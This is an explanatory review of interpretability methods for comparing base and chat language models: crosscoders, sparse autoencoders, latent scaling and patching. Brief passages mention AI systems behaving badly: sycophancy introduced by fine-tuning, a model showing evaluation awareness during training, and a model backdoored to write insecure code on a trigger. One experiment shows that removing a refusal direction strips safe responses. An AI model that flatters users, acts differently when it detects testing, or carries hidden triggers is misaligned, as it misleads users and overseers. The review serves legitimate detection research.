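# Methods other than joint crosscoders for comparing the features of base and chat models

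## Base models, chat models and the joint crosscoder

A base model is a language model that has only been pre-trained. It has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, and it continues whatever text it receives. Post-training, a second and much shorter stage, turns it into a chat model, which answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Model diffing is the study of what post-training changes inside the model, and is named after the "diff" that programmers use to see which lines of a file have changed. Much of it relies on learned dictionaries of features, which are long lists of directions in a model's internal state. Each direction ideally represents one property of the text. The best-known of these tools, the joint crosscoder, learns a single dictionary for both models at once. Other methods use the same components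 as the crosscoder, but work from a dictionary for one model, from one for each model, or from the difference between the two models.

### What post-training does, and why anyone looks inside

Post-training usually runs in stages. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect whether a text was in a model's training data, describes a three-stage recipe. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on prompts paired with responses. Direct preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a fixed rule checks the model's answers, for instance to mathematics problems, and supplies the reward.

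Researchers don't yet know how much of the resulting behaviour is new to the model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. Consistent with this, Anthropic researchers found a direction in several chat models that is associated with the Assistant character, and a very similar direction in the base versions, where it was already associated with therapists, consultants and coaches. So when a chat model politely refuses a request, comparing its outputs with the base model's doesn't show whether the refusal relies on something post-training built or something the base model already had but seldom used.

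Model diffing also has a practical motive, which *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), the note that introduced the crosscoder, explains by comparison with software review, where engineers check only what has changed since the last version. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pre-training, as *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) points out, so its effects should be limited in scope and easier to understand than a whole model. Problems such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) also often appear during fine-tuning, and behavioural tests catch them only when somebody thinks to test for them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) suggests that model diffing could have flagged the overly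 sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 before OpenAI released it. The paper also cites Anthropic's use of the technique to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to show awareness of evaluations during training.

### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes text through a stack of blocks. For each token, it keeps a vector called the residual stream. Each block takes this vector as input and adds its result to it, which is why *MoRFI* (2026), following earlier work, treats the stream as a communication channel between blocks. The vector at one layer and one token is called an activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model used in much of this research, an activation is a list of 2,304 numbers.

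Those numbers are rarely interpretable individually. Researchers usually assume that a model represents a feature, a property of the text such as "the user has asked for something harmful", as a direction in the space of activations. A model can represent many more features than the space has dimensions, as long as each one occurs in only a small share of texts. Researchers call this superposition.

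A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover the directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths f(x), one for each entry in the dictionary, and its decoder adds up the entries' directions in proportion to those strengths to rebuild the activation. In the notation of Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, slightly simplified:

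f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = Σ_i f_i(x) d_i + b_dec

Here W_enc, b_enc and b_dec are learned weights, σ is a function that sets most strengths to exactly zero and keeps the rest positive, and d_i is the decoder direction of entry i. Each entry is called a latent, and it fires on a token when its strength there is above zero. A latent is an estimate of a feature, and the estimate can be bad. The latent may fire on several unrelated things or cover only part of the feature.

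Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term of the SAE's loss is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many latents at once. For a dictionary of a given size, reducing one term tends to increase the other, and λ sets the balance between them. Without the second term, the SAE could reconstruct activations well from combinations of latents that nobody could interpret.

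The older choice for S is the L1 penalty, the sum of all the strengths. It is easy to optimise, but it penalises how strongly latents fire as well as how many fire. If a single latent with a direction of length one should contribute an amount a to an activation, the loss (a − f)² + λf is lowest at a strength of f = a − λ/2. The contribution is therefore too small, and any contribution that should be below λ/2 becomes zero. Training could also lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without making fewer latents fire. To prevent this, designers either fix every direction at length one or multiply each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction.

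The alternative is to limit the number of active latents directly, which does not penalize a latent for firing strongly. A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest latents for each activation and sets all others to zero. BatchTopK, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced, applies the limit to a whole batch, keeping the n × k highest latent strengths across n activations. A token that carries little information may then use one latent, while a token that carries a lot may use more than eighty. After training, a fixed threshold estimated from the training batches replaces the batch limit, so the result for one token no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch.

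### The joint crosscoder

A crosscoder for model diffing is close to an SAE on two activations laid end to end. That is how a comment under the open replication by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder Paper for Model-Diffing*, explains it. The same text goes through both models, and the encoder reads the base activation and the chat activation for the same token at the same layer. It produces one set of strengths. The decoder then rebuilds each activation separately, so every latent has a single strength f and two directions, d_base and d_chat:

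base reconstruction = Σ f d_base + constant

chat reconstruction = Σ f d_chat + constant

The loss is the sum of the two models' reconstruction errors. The original L1 version also adds the penalty μ Σ f (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖), where ‖d‖ is the length of a direction.

An ordinary SAE on the stacked activations would use the length of the combined vector, √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²), instead of that sum of lengths. Suppose a latent has a chat direction of length 1 and a base direction of length 0.1. The base direction adds only about 0.005 to the combined length, but it adds its full 0.1 to the sum. Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum when looking for structure specific to one model, because it pushes a direction of little use all the way to zero.

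If a latent's base direction has shrunk to nothing, the crosscoder does not need it to rebuild the base model, and a natural reading is that the feature exists only in the chat model. The relative decoder norm turns this reading into a score. As Minder and colleagues write it:

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

A score of 0 means that the chat direction has zero length, 0.5 means that the two directions are equally long, and 1 means that the base direction has zero length. By the usual cut-offs, latents from 0 to 0.1 are base-only, those from 0.4 to 0.6 are shared, and those from 0.9 to 1 are chat-only. A chat-only latent therefore has a base direction at most a fifth as long as its chat direction, while in a shared latent the shorter direction is at least four fifths as long as the other. Latents between these bands belong to none of the three classes. Some researchers,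 including Jiralerspong and Bricken, instead divide one length by the sum of both. A latent that scores 0.9 on the first formula scores 0.83 on the second, so the same cut-off selects different latents in papers that use different formulas.

In the first studies, the scores fell into three clear clusters, one of latents shared by both models and one of latents exclusive to each. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, and found four to five thousand latents exclusive to each model. Kissane and colleagues trained one on Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 latents and found about 225 specific to the chat model and 60 to the base model. In both studies, the two directions of a shared latent nearly always pointed the same way. Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents they found.

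### False chat-only latents

Minder and colleagues attributed part of the problem to the L1 penalty, which can act in two ways to produce chat-only latents for concepts that both models represent.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes a lot to the chat model's activations and a little to the base model's. If the base contribution is small enough, the penalty drives the base direction to zero during training, just as the L1 penalty in an SAE removes a weak contribution. The concept is still present in the base activation, but in the part that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

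Latent decoupling does not change the reconstruction. Suppose a concept has a direction of length 1 in each model and fires with strength α in both. One shared latent can represent it, with a penalty of α(1 + 1) = 2α. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent that always fire together can represent it equally well, with a penalty of α(1 + 0) + α(0 + 1) = 2α. The loss is the same, so training does not favour the shared latent, even though it is the accurate description. More realistically, a concept may fire in both models on some texts and in only one of them on others. An accurate dictionary would need three latents for this (shared, base-only and chat-only), but the L1 crosscoder reaches the same loss with two. The L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B contained 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had nearly the same direction.

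BatchTopK removes most of both problems. It puts no direct penalty on the length of a direction, so a weak base direction can survive, and it counts active latents, so two latents that do the work of one use up two places. To measure the effect, the team used latent scaling, a test of how well a latent explains each model's activations, and called a chat-only latent false if it explained the base model more than 0.6 times as well as the chat model. They ran the comparison on three pairs of base and chat models and on two narrower cases of further fine-tuning:

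| Models compared | L1: latents exclusive to the fine-tuned model | False | BatchTopK: latents exclusive to the fine-tuned model | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version of it | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
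| A 1.5B reasoning model before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

Counts of "new" features from L1 crosscoders, including those in the two early studies, are therefore probably much too high. The zeros in the last two rows do not necessarily mean that no latents are model-specific. In the medical comparison, latent scaling identified 13 latents of the BatchTopK crosscoder as strongly specific to the medical model, though none had a relative decoder norm of 0.9 or more.

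### The pull towards shared latents

Changing the sparsity rule does not remove the bias toward shared latents that comes from joint training itself. A dictionary has room for a limited number of latents, and only a limited number may fire at once. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a post that accompanies the work of Minder and colleagues, explains that a shared latent lowers the reconstruction error for both models while taking up only one slot. For example, a shared latent that lowers each model's error by 0.6 has a total benefit of 1.2, so it displaces a chat-specific latent that lowers the chat model's error by 1.0. Minder and colleagues tried letting each model select its top latents independently. This produced more chat-only latents, but the additional ones suffered from decoupling, and the number of truly chat-specific latents did not rise. The bias is therefore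 apparently useful in one respect, because it keeps out duplicate latents.

It also affects how often exclusive latents fire and how easy they are to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many fired in contexts with no evident connection. They reproduced the pattern with synthetic activations whose true features they knew. Exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often when the dictionary had 4,096 latents for 450 features, but exclusive ones fired more often when it had 1,024 latents for 700 features. They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. An exclusive latent helps with only one model, so it is worth including only if it fires in many contexts, which makes it hard to interpret. Real dictionaries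 are crowded in this way, since even the largest have far fewer latents than a model has features.

Several groups have modified the crosscoder in response. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designate about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents as shared and penalise them much less, so that they absorb what the models have in common. Most of the exclusive latents then became readable, and in a comparison of a base model with a fine-tuned one they concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve part of the dictionary for each model. On synthetic data this recovered more of the exclusive concepts but also produced more false alarms. For narrow fine-tuning, where the change is small and rare, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, report that shared latents still take up the active slots even with BatchTopK, and they add a loss term for the difference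 between the two activations. The joint design remains in use. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) applies a crosscoder with 6% of its latents forced to be shared, and fits the boundaries between the classes to the data instead of fixing them in advance.

### Methods without a joint dictionary

Minder and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that the crosscoder might be unnecessary. If latent scaling can identify chat-specific latents, it might also do so in other kinds of dictionary. Four approaches do not use a crosscoder.

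- **Applying a base SAE unchanged.** Researchers run a dictionary trained on the base model over the chat model's activations and look for latents that fire in new places, which, as Lindsey and colleagues note, shows how the chat model uses existing abstractions in new contexts.
- **Fine-tuning a base SAE.** The dictionary starts from the base model and continues training on the chat model's activations, as in the stage-wise diffing of Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, or in the chat versions of base dictionaries in Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.
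- **Training one SAE on each model.** Feature matching then pairs the latents of the two dictionaries by similarity, and those left without a partner are candidates for features that only one model has.
- **Training a diff-SAE.** This dictionary learns from the chat activation minus the base activation, so that whatever the models have in common largely cancels out before training and cannot crowd out the change, a problem that *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) calls dilution in the crosscoder.

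## What counts as a new feature and how newness is measured

Each of these four approaches produces a list of latents described as new, chat-specific or changed, but those words can refer to several different kinds of change in a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, distinguishes features that training introduces, amplifies or repurposes. A feature's direction can also rotate, and several old features can combine into something that behaves like a new one.

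### Five changes under one name

Suppose a feature contributes a(x)d to the activation on a text x, where the unit vector d is the feature's direction and a(x) is its strength on that text. The chat model starts with the base model's weights, so researchers can usually compare directions between the two models. Post-training may change the strengths, the direction or both.

| Change | Base model | Chat model | What is new |
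|---|---|---|---|
| A direction the base model did not use | a(x) is near zero on all texts | a(x) is large on some texts | The representation |
| An old direction in new contexts | a(x) is large on some texts | a(x) is large on other texts | The use |
| An old direction that fires more strongly | a(x) | c·a(x), with c above 1 | The use |
| An old direction that has turned | d | d′, at an angle to d | Part of the representation |
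| A new combination of old directions | d₁, d₂ and d₃ mostly occur separately | d₁, d₂ and d₃ occur together | The use |

One chat-only latent in the BatchTopK crosscoder of Minder and colleagues may represent a direction that the base model did not use. It fires when a user asks about the chat model's own experiences, reaching a strength of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?" A base model continues text by any author, so a direction that marks questions about the model itself would be of little use to it.

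Refusal provides an example of repurposed features, which are old directions that fire in new contexts. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran one base SAE on both versions of Gemma 2 2B and measured how much more strongly each latent fired on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. Only five latents ranked in the top 64 for both models. The other 59 on the chat model's list are also in the base model's dictionary, but they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones mainly after post-training. There is a similar hint in the L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues, where the two latents in 60% of the near-duplicate pairs of base-only and chat-only latents mostly fire strongly on different texts. Both models seem to represent these concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts.

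Emotions are a simple case of changed strength. Anthropic explains that representing emotions helps a model predict what people write during pre-training, and that the assistant character may draw on those representations later. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the post-training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the activation of emotions such as "gloomy" and "reflective" and lowered that of "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". Strength and context are often hard to separate. For example, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) ranks latents by how much their average activation rises after fine-tuning, which can happen because a latent fires more strongly on the same texts or because it fires on more texts.

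The usual measure of turning is the cosine between the old direction and the new one, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Bricken and colleagues used it on a model trained to write insecure code in response to a trigger. One of the two latents that turned most fires on code that unpacks files outside the intended folder. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) applies the same measure to language models that learn to process images. If the cosine is c, the part of the new direction perpendicular to the old one has length √(1 − c²). At a cosine of 0.74 that length is 0.67, so a direction with a fairly high cosine can still contain much new content. But Bricken and colleagues warn that the whole representation might rotate during fine-tuning without any important change in what the model does.

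In the case of combinations, a base model might have separate directions for explosives, step-by-step instructions and somebody making a request, and the chat model might come to activate all three together whenever a user wants help with something dangerous. Galichin and colleagues found some evidence that refusal combines base-model features in this way. They approximated the chat model's refusal direction with a weighted sum of 64 directions from the base SAE. The approximation's cosine similarity with the actual direction was only 0.51, but when they removed it from the chat model's activations, the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from nearly all to about a tenth.

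The difference between a new combination of old directions and a new direction is a matter of degree. The dictionary in that experiment has 65,536 latents, many times the 2,304 dimensions of the activations, so some weighted sum of old directions can reproduce almost any direction. Calling a direction a combination is therefore informative only if a few old directions are enough to reproduce it. A dictionary trained on the chat model may also give a frequent combination of old directions its own latent, which then looks new, because one latent uses less of the sparsity budget than several.

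### An old direction with a new effect

Some changes don't fit any row of the table. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model drops one line of reasoning and tries another. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned for reasoning. They ran both models on the same reasoning texts. For each model, they averaged the layer 10 activations from roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each instance of backtracking, then subtracted the overall average. The two resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Adding either vector to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack more, but neither had that effect on the base model.

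The direction was therefore present before fine-tuning, and it appeared on the same texts. At least part of what fine-tuning changed is how the later layers respond to it. Ward and colleagues note that they looked at only one reasoning model. They also note that the direction is active on many tokens where no backtracking follows, so it is probably one of several signals involved.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to separate the ability to carry out a reasoning step from the knowledge of when to use it. For each kind of step, such as checking a result, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards the reasoning model's next token. The base model then wrote the solutions, while a small SAE on the reasoning model's activations chose which vector to add and when. On three sets of mathematics problems,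 this hybrid closed about 76% of the gap between base and reasoning model for four models trained by reinforcement learning, and about 11% for four models trained on another model's written reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while learning from another model's reasoning gives it new ones.

The 76% is good evidence that the base models could be pushed into the right steps, but weaker evidence that they already used those directions themselves, because the team fitted the vectors to the reasoning models' output. The 11% is also ambiguous, since a handful of vectors may be too crude for some kinds of reasoning. Still, the result fits that of Ward and colleagues better than the two titles suggest. Their reasoning model learned from another model's output, and steering its base version did not produce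 backtracking either. The base version already had the direction but apparently lacked the mechanism that acts on it, so whether fine-tuning "added" backtracking depends on whether one counts the direction or the mechanism.

### Latent scaling

A dictionary's contents are weak evidence of whether a feature is new. A latent may be missing from a base SAE because the dictionary was too small or was not trained on chat transcripts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* identifies this difficulty in attributing a feature to fine-tuning as a general challenge for model diffing. Latent scaling, which Minder and colleagues developed to check their crosscoder, avoids part of the problem by using the models' activations directly. It needs only a latent's direction d and its strengths f(x), so researchers can apply it to any of the dictionaries in this field.

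Take a set of tokens x and the activations h(x) of one model. Latent scaling finds the number β by which one should multiply the latent's contribution to get as close as possible to those activations. That is, β minimises

Σ ‖β f(x) d − h(x)‖²

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Multiplying out the square gives

β² Σ f(x)² ‖d‖² − 2β Σ f(x) d·h(x) + Σ ‖h(x)‖²

This is a parabola in β. Its lowest point is where the derivative, 2β Σ f(x)²‖d‖² − 2 Σ f(x) d·h(x), equals zero:

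β = Σ f(x) d·h(x) / Σ f(x)² ‖d‖²

If d has length one, d·h(x) is the projection of the activation onto d, or how far the activation extends in that direction. Researchers compute β once with the base activations and once with the chat activations, and divide:

ν = β_base / β_chat

A ratio near 0 means the latent explains almost nothing in the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it explains both models about equally well. Both fits use the same strengths and the same direction, so their denominators cancel. The ratio is therefore the total projection of the base activations onto that direction divided by that of the chat activations, with each token weighted by how strongly the latent fires on it.

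For a small case, let d have length one and let the latent fire on two tokens, with strengths 2 and 1. The base activations have projections of 0.4 and 0.2 onto d, and the chat activations have projections of 2 and 1. Then

β_base = (2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2) / (2² + 1²) = 1/5 = 0.2

β_chat = (2 × 2 + 1 × 1) / (2² + 1²) = 5/5 = 1

and ν = 0.2. The latent fits the chat model perfectly along this direction, and a fifth of its contribution is also present in the base model.

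When the dictionary comes from only one model, it matters which model's activations are used to compute the strengths. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* uses the chat model's activations for its base SAE. The ratio then describes only the texts on which the latent fires in the chat model, because a text where it does not fire has f(x) = 0 and adds nothing to either sum.

ν can be the same for a direction the base model never used and one it used only in other contexts. Suppose the base model uses a direction only in crime fiction, and the chat model uses it only when users ask for something harmful. On the harmful requests the base projection is zero, so ν is also zero, as it would be if the base model had never used the direction. Minder and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for the crosscoder, which can't be used to tell a novel latent from an existing one whose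 activation pattern has shifted. Separating the two would require looking at how the base model's activations vary along d on other texts.

Intermediate values are ambiguous too. Minder and colleagues consider a simplified case in which a latent either fires with strength 1 or doesn't fire, and a concept is either present in an activation with size α or absent. In that case, β equals α times the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires. A ratio of 0.2 could therefore mean that the base model represents the concept on every relevant token at a fifth of the chat model's strength, or at full strength on a fifth of those tokens. The ratio can also be 0.2 if the concept's direction has changed, because when the strengths are equal and the cosine between the old and new directions is 0.2, the base projection is a fifth of the chat projection.

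Correlated features cause the opposite error. Suppose post-training adds a new direction, which contributes 1 to the chat projection whenever its latent fires. An older feature, present in both models, tends to occur on the same tokens, and its direction overlaps with the new one enough to add 0.4 to each projection. The base projection is then 0.4 and the chat projection 1.4, so ν is 0.29 even though the direction is new. Superposition makes such overlaps normal. Minder and colleagues use a ratio instead of β_base alone because dividing by β_chat reduces the effect of these overlaps, but it does not eliminate the effect.

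No natural gap separates low ratios from high ones. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, 301 latents have a ratio below 0.2, 979 are below 0.4, 2,035 are below 0.6 and 3,269 are below 0.8. The choice of cut-off can therefore change the number of "chat-specific" features tenfold. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* points out that nobody knows the right answer for a real chat model. This makes a cut-off hard to calibrate.

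For crosscoders, Minder and colleagues also compute the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. A high ratio in the reconstructed part suggests latent decoupling, and a high ratio in the missed part suggests complete shrinkage. They call a chat-only latent truly chat-specific if the first ratio is below 0.5 and the second is below 0.2.

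### The patching test

A latent can be specific to the chat model and have almost no influence on what the model writes. To measure influence, Minder and colleagues use patching, which means replacing an activation inside a running model. The test has four steps:

1. Run the same text through both models and record their activations at one layer.
2. Add the contributions of a chosen set of latents S to the base activation: h_S(x) = h_base(x) + Σ f_j(x) d_j, where the sum runs over the latents j in S and d_j is the latent's direction for the chat model.
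3. Put h_S(x) in place of the chat model's own activation and run the chat model's remaining layers.
4. Compare the resulting next-token probabilities with those of the unmodified chat model.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If p(t) is the probability of token t after patching and q(t) is its probability in the unmodified chat model, then

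KL = Σ p(t) ln(p(t) / q(t))

where the sum runs over all tokens t. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The baseline is the KL divergence with the plain base activation and no latents added. The KL gap recovered is the share of that baseline which disappears:

KL gap recovered = 1 − KL with S added / KL with nothing added

In a simplified example, only two first tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. The chat model refuses with probability 0.8. With the plain base activation, the probability is 0.1, which gives a KL divergence of 1.15. Adding a few latents raises the probability to 0.5 and lowers the KL divergence to 0.22. The latents recover about 81% of the gap in KL divergence but only four sevenths of the gap in probability, because KL divergence gives large errors more weight than small ones.

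If a latent also has a direction in the base model, patching must subtract the base contribution before adding the chat contribution. Otherwise the patched activation contains the concept twice. Minder and colleagues do this when they replace all of a crosscoder's latents at once to measure the most that the dictionary can recover. They also patch in only the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, to measure how much relevant information the dictionary missed. They ran the test on 512 conversations and reported results separately for the first nine tokens of each response, leaving out the very first one. The KL divergence on these tokens is more than three times as large as over whole responses, so the choice of tokens affects which latents look important.

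The patching test measures how much a direction affects behaviour, not whether the direction is new. An old direction that fires twice as strongly after post-training may recover a large part of the gap, but an entirely new direction for a rare kind of request will recover almost none of it, because the average includes thousands of tokens on which that direction never fires.

The gap also excludes changes that post-training made after the patched layer, since the chat model's later layers run in every condition, including the baseline. Ward and colleagues' backtracking direction, which affects backtracking only in the reasoning model, would be easy to miss for this reason. It is already in the base activations at layer 10, so latent scaling would probably class it as shared, and adding it again would do little to close the gap.

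## Applying an unchanged base dictionary to the chat model

The simplest alternative to a crosscoder is to run a frozen base SAE on the chat model's activations, which requires no new training. If the SAE reconstructs them about as well as it reconstructs the base model's activations, researchers conclude that the two models largely share their features.

Two measures of reconstruction are common. Unexplained variance is the squared error, divided by the error that would result from always guessing the average activation x̄:

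unexplained variance = mean ‖x − x̂‖² / mean ‖x − x̄‖²

The fraction of variance unexplained is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one that is no better than always predicting the average activation. Added loss measures how much worse the model predicts the next token when researchers replace its activations with their reconstructions.

### Where base dictionaries transfer

In 2024, interpretability researchers tested whether SAEs transfer between base and chat models, using Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the first version of Gemma 2B. For each, they trained one SAE on a middle layer of the base model and another on the same layer of the chat model, using the same general text, and then applied each SAE to the other model. On the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base SAE gave nearly the same next-token loss as the chat model's own SAE, although it used more latents per token. Results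 for Qwen were similar. The researchers attributed this to the two models' activations being very similar.

The researchers also found two kinds of failure. Fewer than 1% of tokens, mostly the marker that opens a text and some line breaks, have activation vectors of unusual length. Each SAE reconstructed the other model's outliers so badly that the researchers left these tokens out of most measurements, though briefly fine-tuning the SAE later solved the problem. The base SAE did not transfer at all on Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually strongly in post-training.

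*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* also tests narrower fine-tuning, using a mathematics version of Mistral-7B and a Python version of Gemma 2B. The average cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned activations was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. The Mistral SAE explained 68% of the variance in the original model's activations and 58% in the fine-tuned model's. For Gemma, the ratio of unexplained to total variance rose from 0.03 to more than 11, so the reconstruction was far worse than a constant guess. The Python model was derived from the chat version of Gemma 2B, on which transfer had already failed.

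Later models have mostly behaved like Mistral. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that a base SAE adds almost the same loss in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. In *Llama Scope* (2024), a base SAE adds less loss in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B than in the base version. The paper attributes the difference to the chat tasks, where errors affect the model less, so the result does not mean that the SAE fits the chat model better.

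| Model that supplied the SAE | Model it was then applied to | Added loss in the first | Added loss in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base | Chat version | 0.863 | 0.886 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | Chat version | 0.162 | 0.090 |
| Mistral-7B, base | Mathematics version | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2B (first version), base | Python version | 0.51 | 4.21 |

Added loss and unexplained variance can give different results. For *Gemma Scope*, Google's release of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) ran base SAEs on 1,024 responses written by the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The base SAEs added hardly more loss than SAEs trained on the chat model itself, but they compared less well on unexplained variance. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning mostly changes the weight of old features and also adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect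 on next-token prediction. The new features would increase the unexplained variance without increasing the loss much.

Transfer also depends on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing left to right. A base SAE and one trained on the instruction-tuned model had nearly identical effects at every layer tested except the deepest. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that a base SAE for a late layer of Qwen3 1.7B explained only about half of the variance in the chat version's activations. Even so, many researchers now treat transfer as established. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), for instance, cites the earlier results to justify applying base SAEs directly to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

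### The feature drift hypothesis

Galichin and colleagues explain transfer differently. They propose that the chat model's activations differ substantially from the base model's but are built from the same features, which fire at different times and strengths. They call this feature drift.

They tested six models, two each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, at about 35%, 55% and 75% of each model's depth. For every model and depth they trained a TopK SAE on the base model with two billion tokens of general text. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, of which 100 could fire on a token. To separate the effect of the text from the effect of the model, they measured unexplained variance in three conditions:

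1. The base model reading general text.
2. The base model reading chat transcripts.
3. The chat model reading chat transcripts.

Switching from general text to chat transcripts raised the unexplained variance by about 5 points, and replacing the base model with the chat model added another 2 to 3, so the unfamiliar text hurt reconstruction more than post-training did. SAEs trained on the chat model and chat transcripts did about 9 points better than the base SAEs. The Qwen models showed little decline in any condition, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the conversations in Qwen's pre-training data.

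The team then ran both versions of each model on the same ten million tokens of general text and kept the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of the total, depending on depth. On this subset they computed two ratios. The explained ratio compares the SAE's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two models' activations:

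explained ratio = ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

Despite the name, a lower value is better. A value below 1 means that the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The results ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The intersection ratio is the number of latents that fire in both models divided by the number that fire in at least one, and it ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model has 100 active latents, a ratio of 0.1 means they share about 18, and a ratio of 0.5 means they share about 67.

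Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that a low overlap could mean either that the latents have been reallocated or that the dictionary represents the chat model poorly. They rule out poor representation because the unexplained variance rose so little. They therefore argue that fine-tuning recombines old concepts instead of creating new ones, with their refusal experiments as the causal evidence.

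That step in the argument is weaker than the measurements. The small rise in unexplained variance is an average over all tokens in chat transcripts, whereas the low overlap comes from a selected minority of tokens in general text, where an SAE could do badly despite doing well on average. The explained ratio does cover those tokens, and the remaining error there is 30% to 70% as large as the squared change between the models. Some of this error is ordinary error that the SAE would also make on the base model. But the remaining error is large enough to include a new component, and Galichin and colleagues report only its size, not what it contains.

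### Changed features or a sensitive encoder

Low overlap between active latents is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the latents change when an activation moves slightly. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, for example, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and ran the starting model's SAE on the activations before and after. The starting model was already a chat model, so the experiment concerns further fine-tuning rather than the step from base to chat. The table gives the cosine similarities at the end of training for the raw activations and for the latent strengths from an SAE with 262,144 latents.

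| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the stable activations hide a substantial change in meaning. Because the SAE's weights are frozen, any change in its output must come from the model, but the size of the output change also depends on the encoder.

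Part of the gap probably arises because the raw cosine understates a real change in the activations. If all activations share a large constant component, any two of them will point in similar directions. Suppose this component accounts for 90% of an activation's squared length, and the remaining 10% carries everything specific to the text. If fine-tuning turns the specific part until its cosine with the original is only 0.6, the cosine of the whole activation is still 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. The SAE subtracts a learned constant before encoding, so its latents mostly reflect the specific part.

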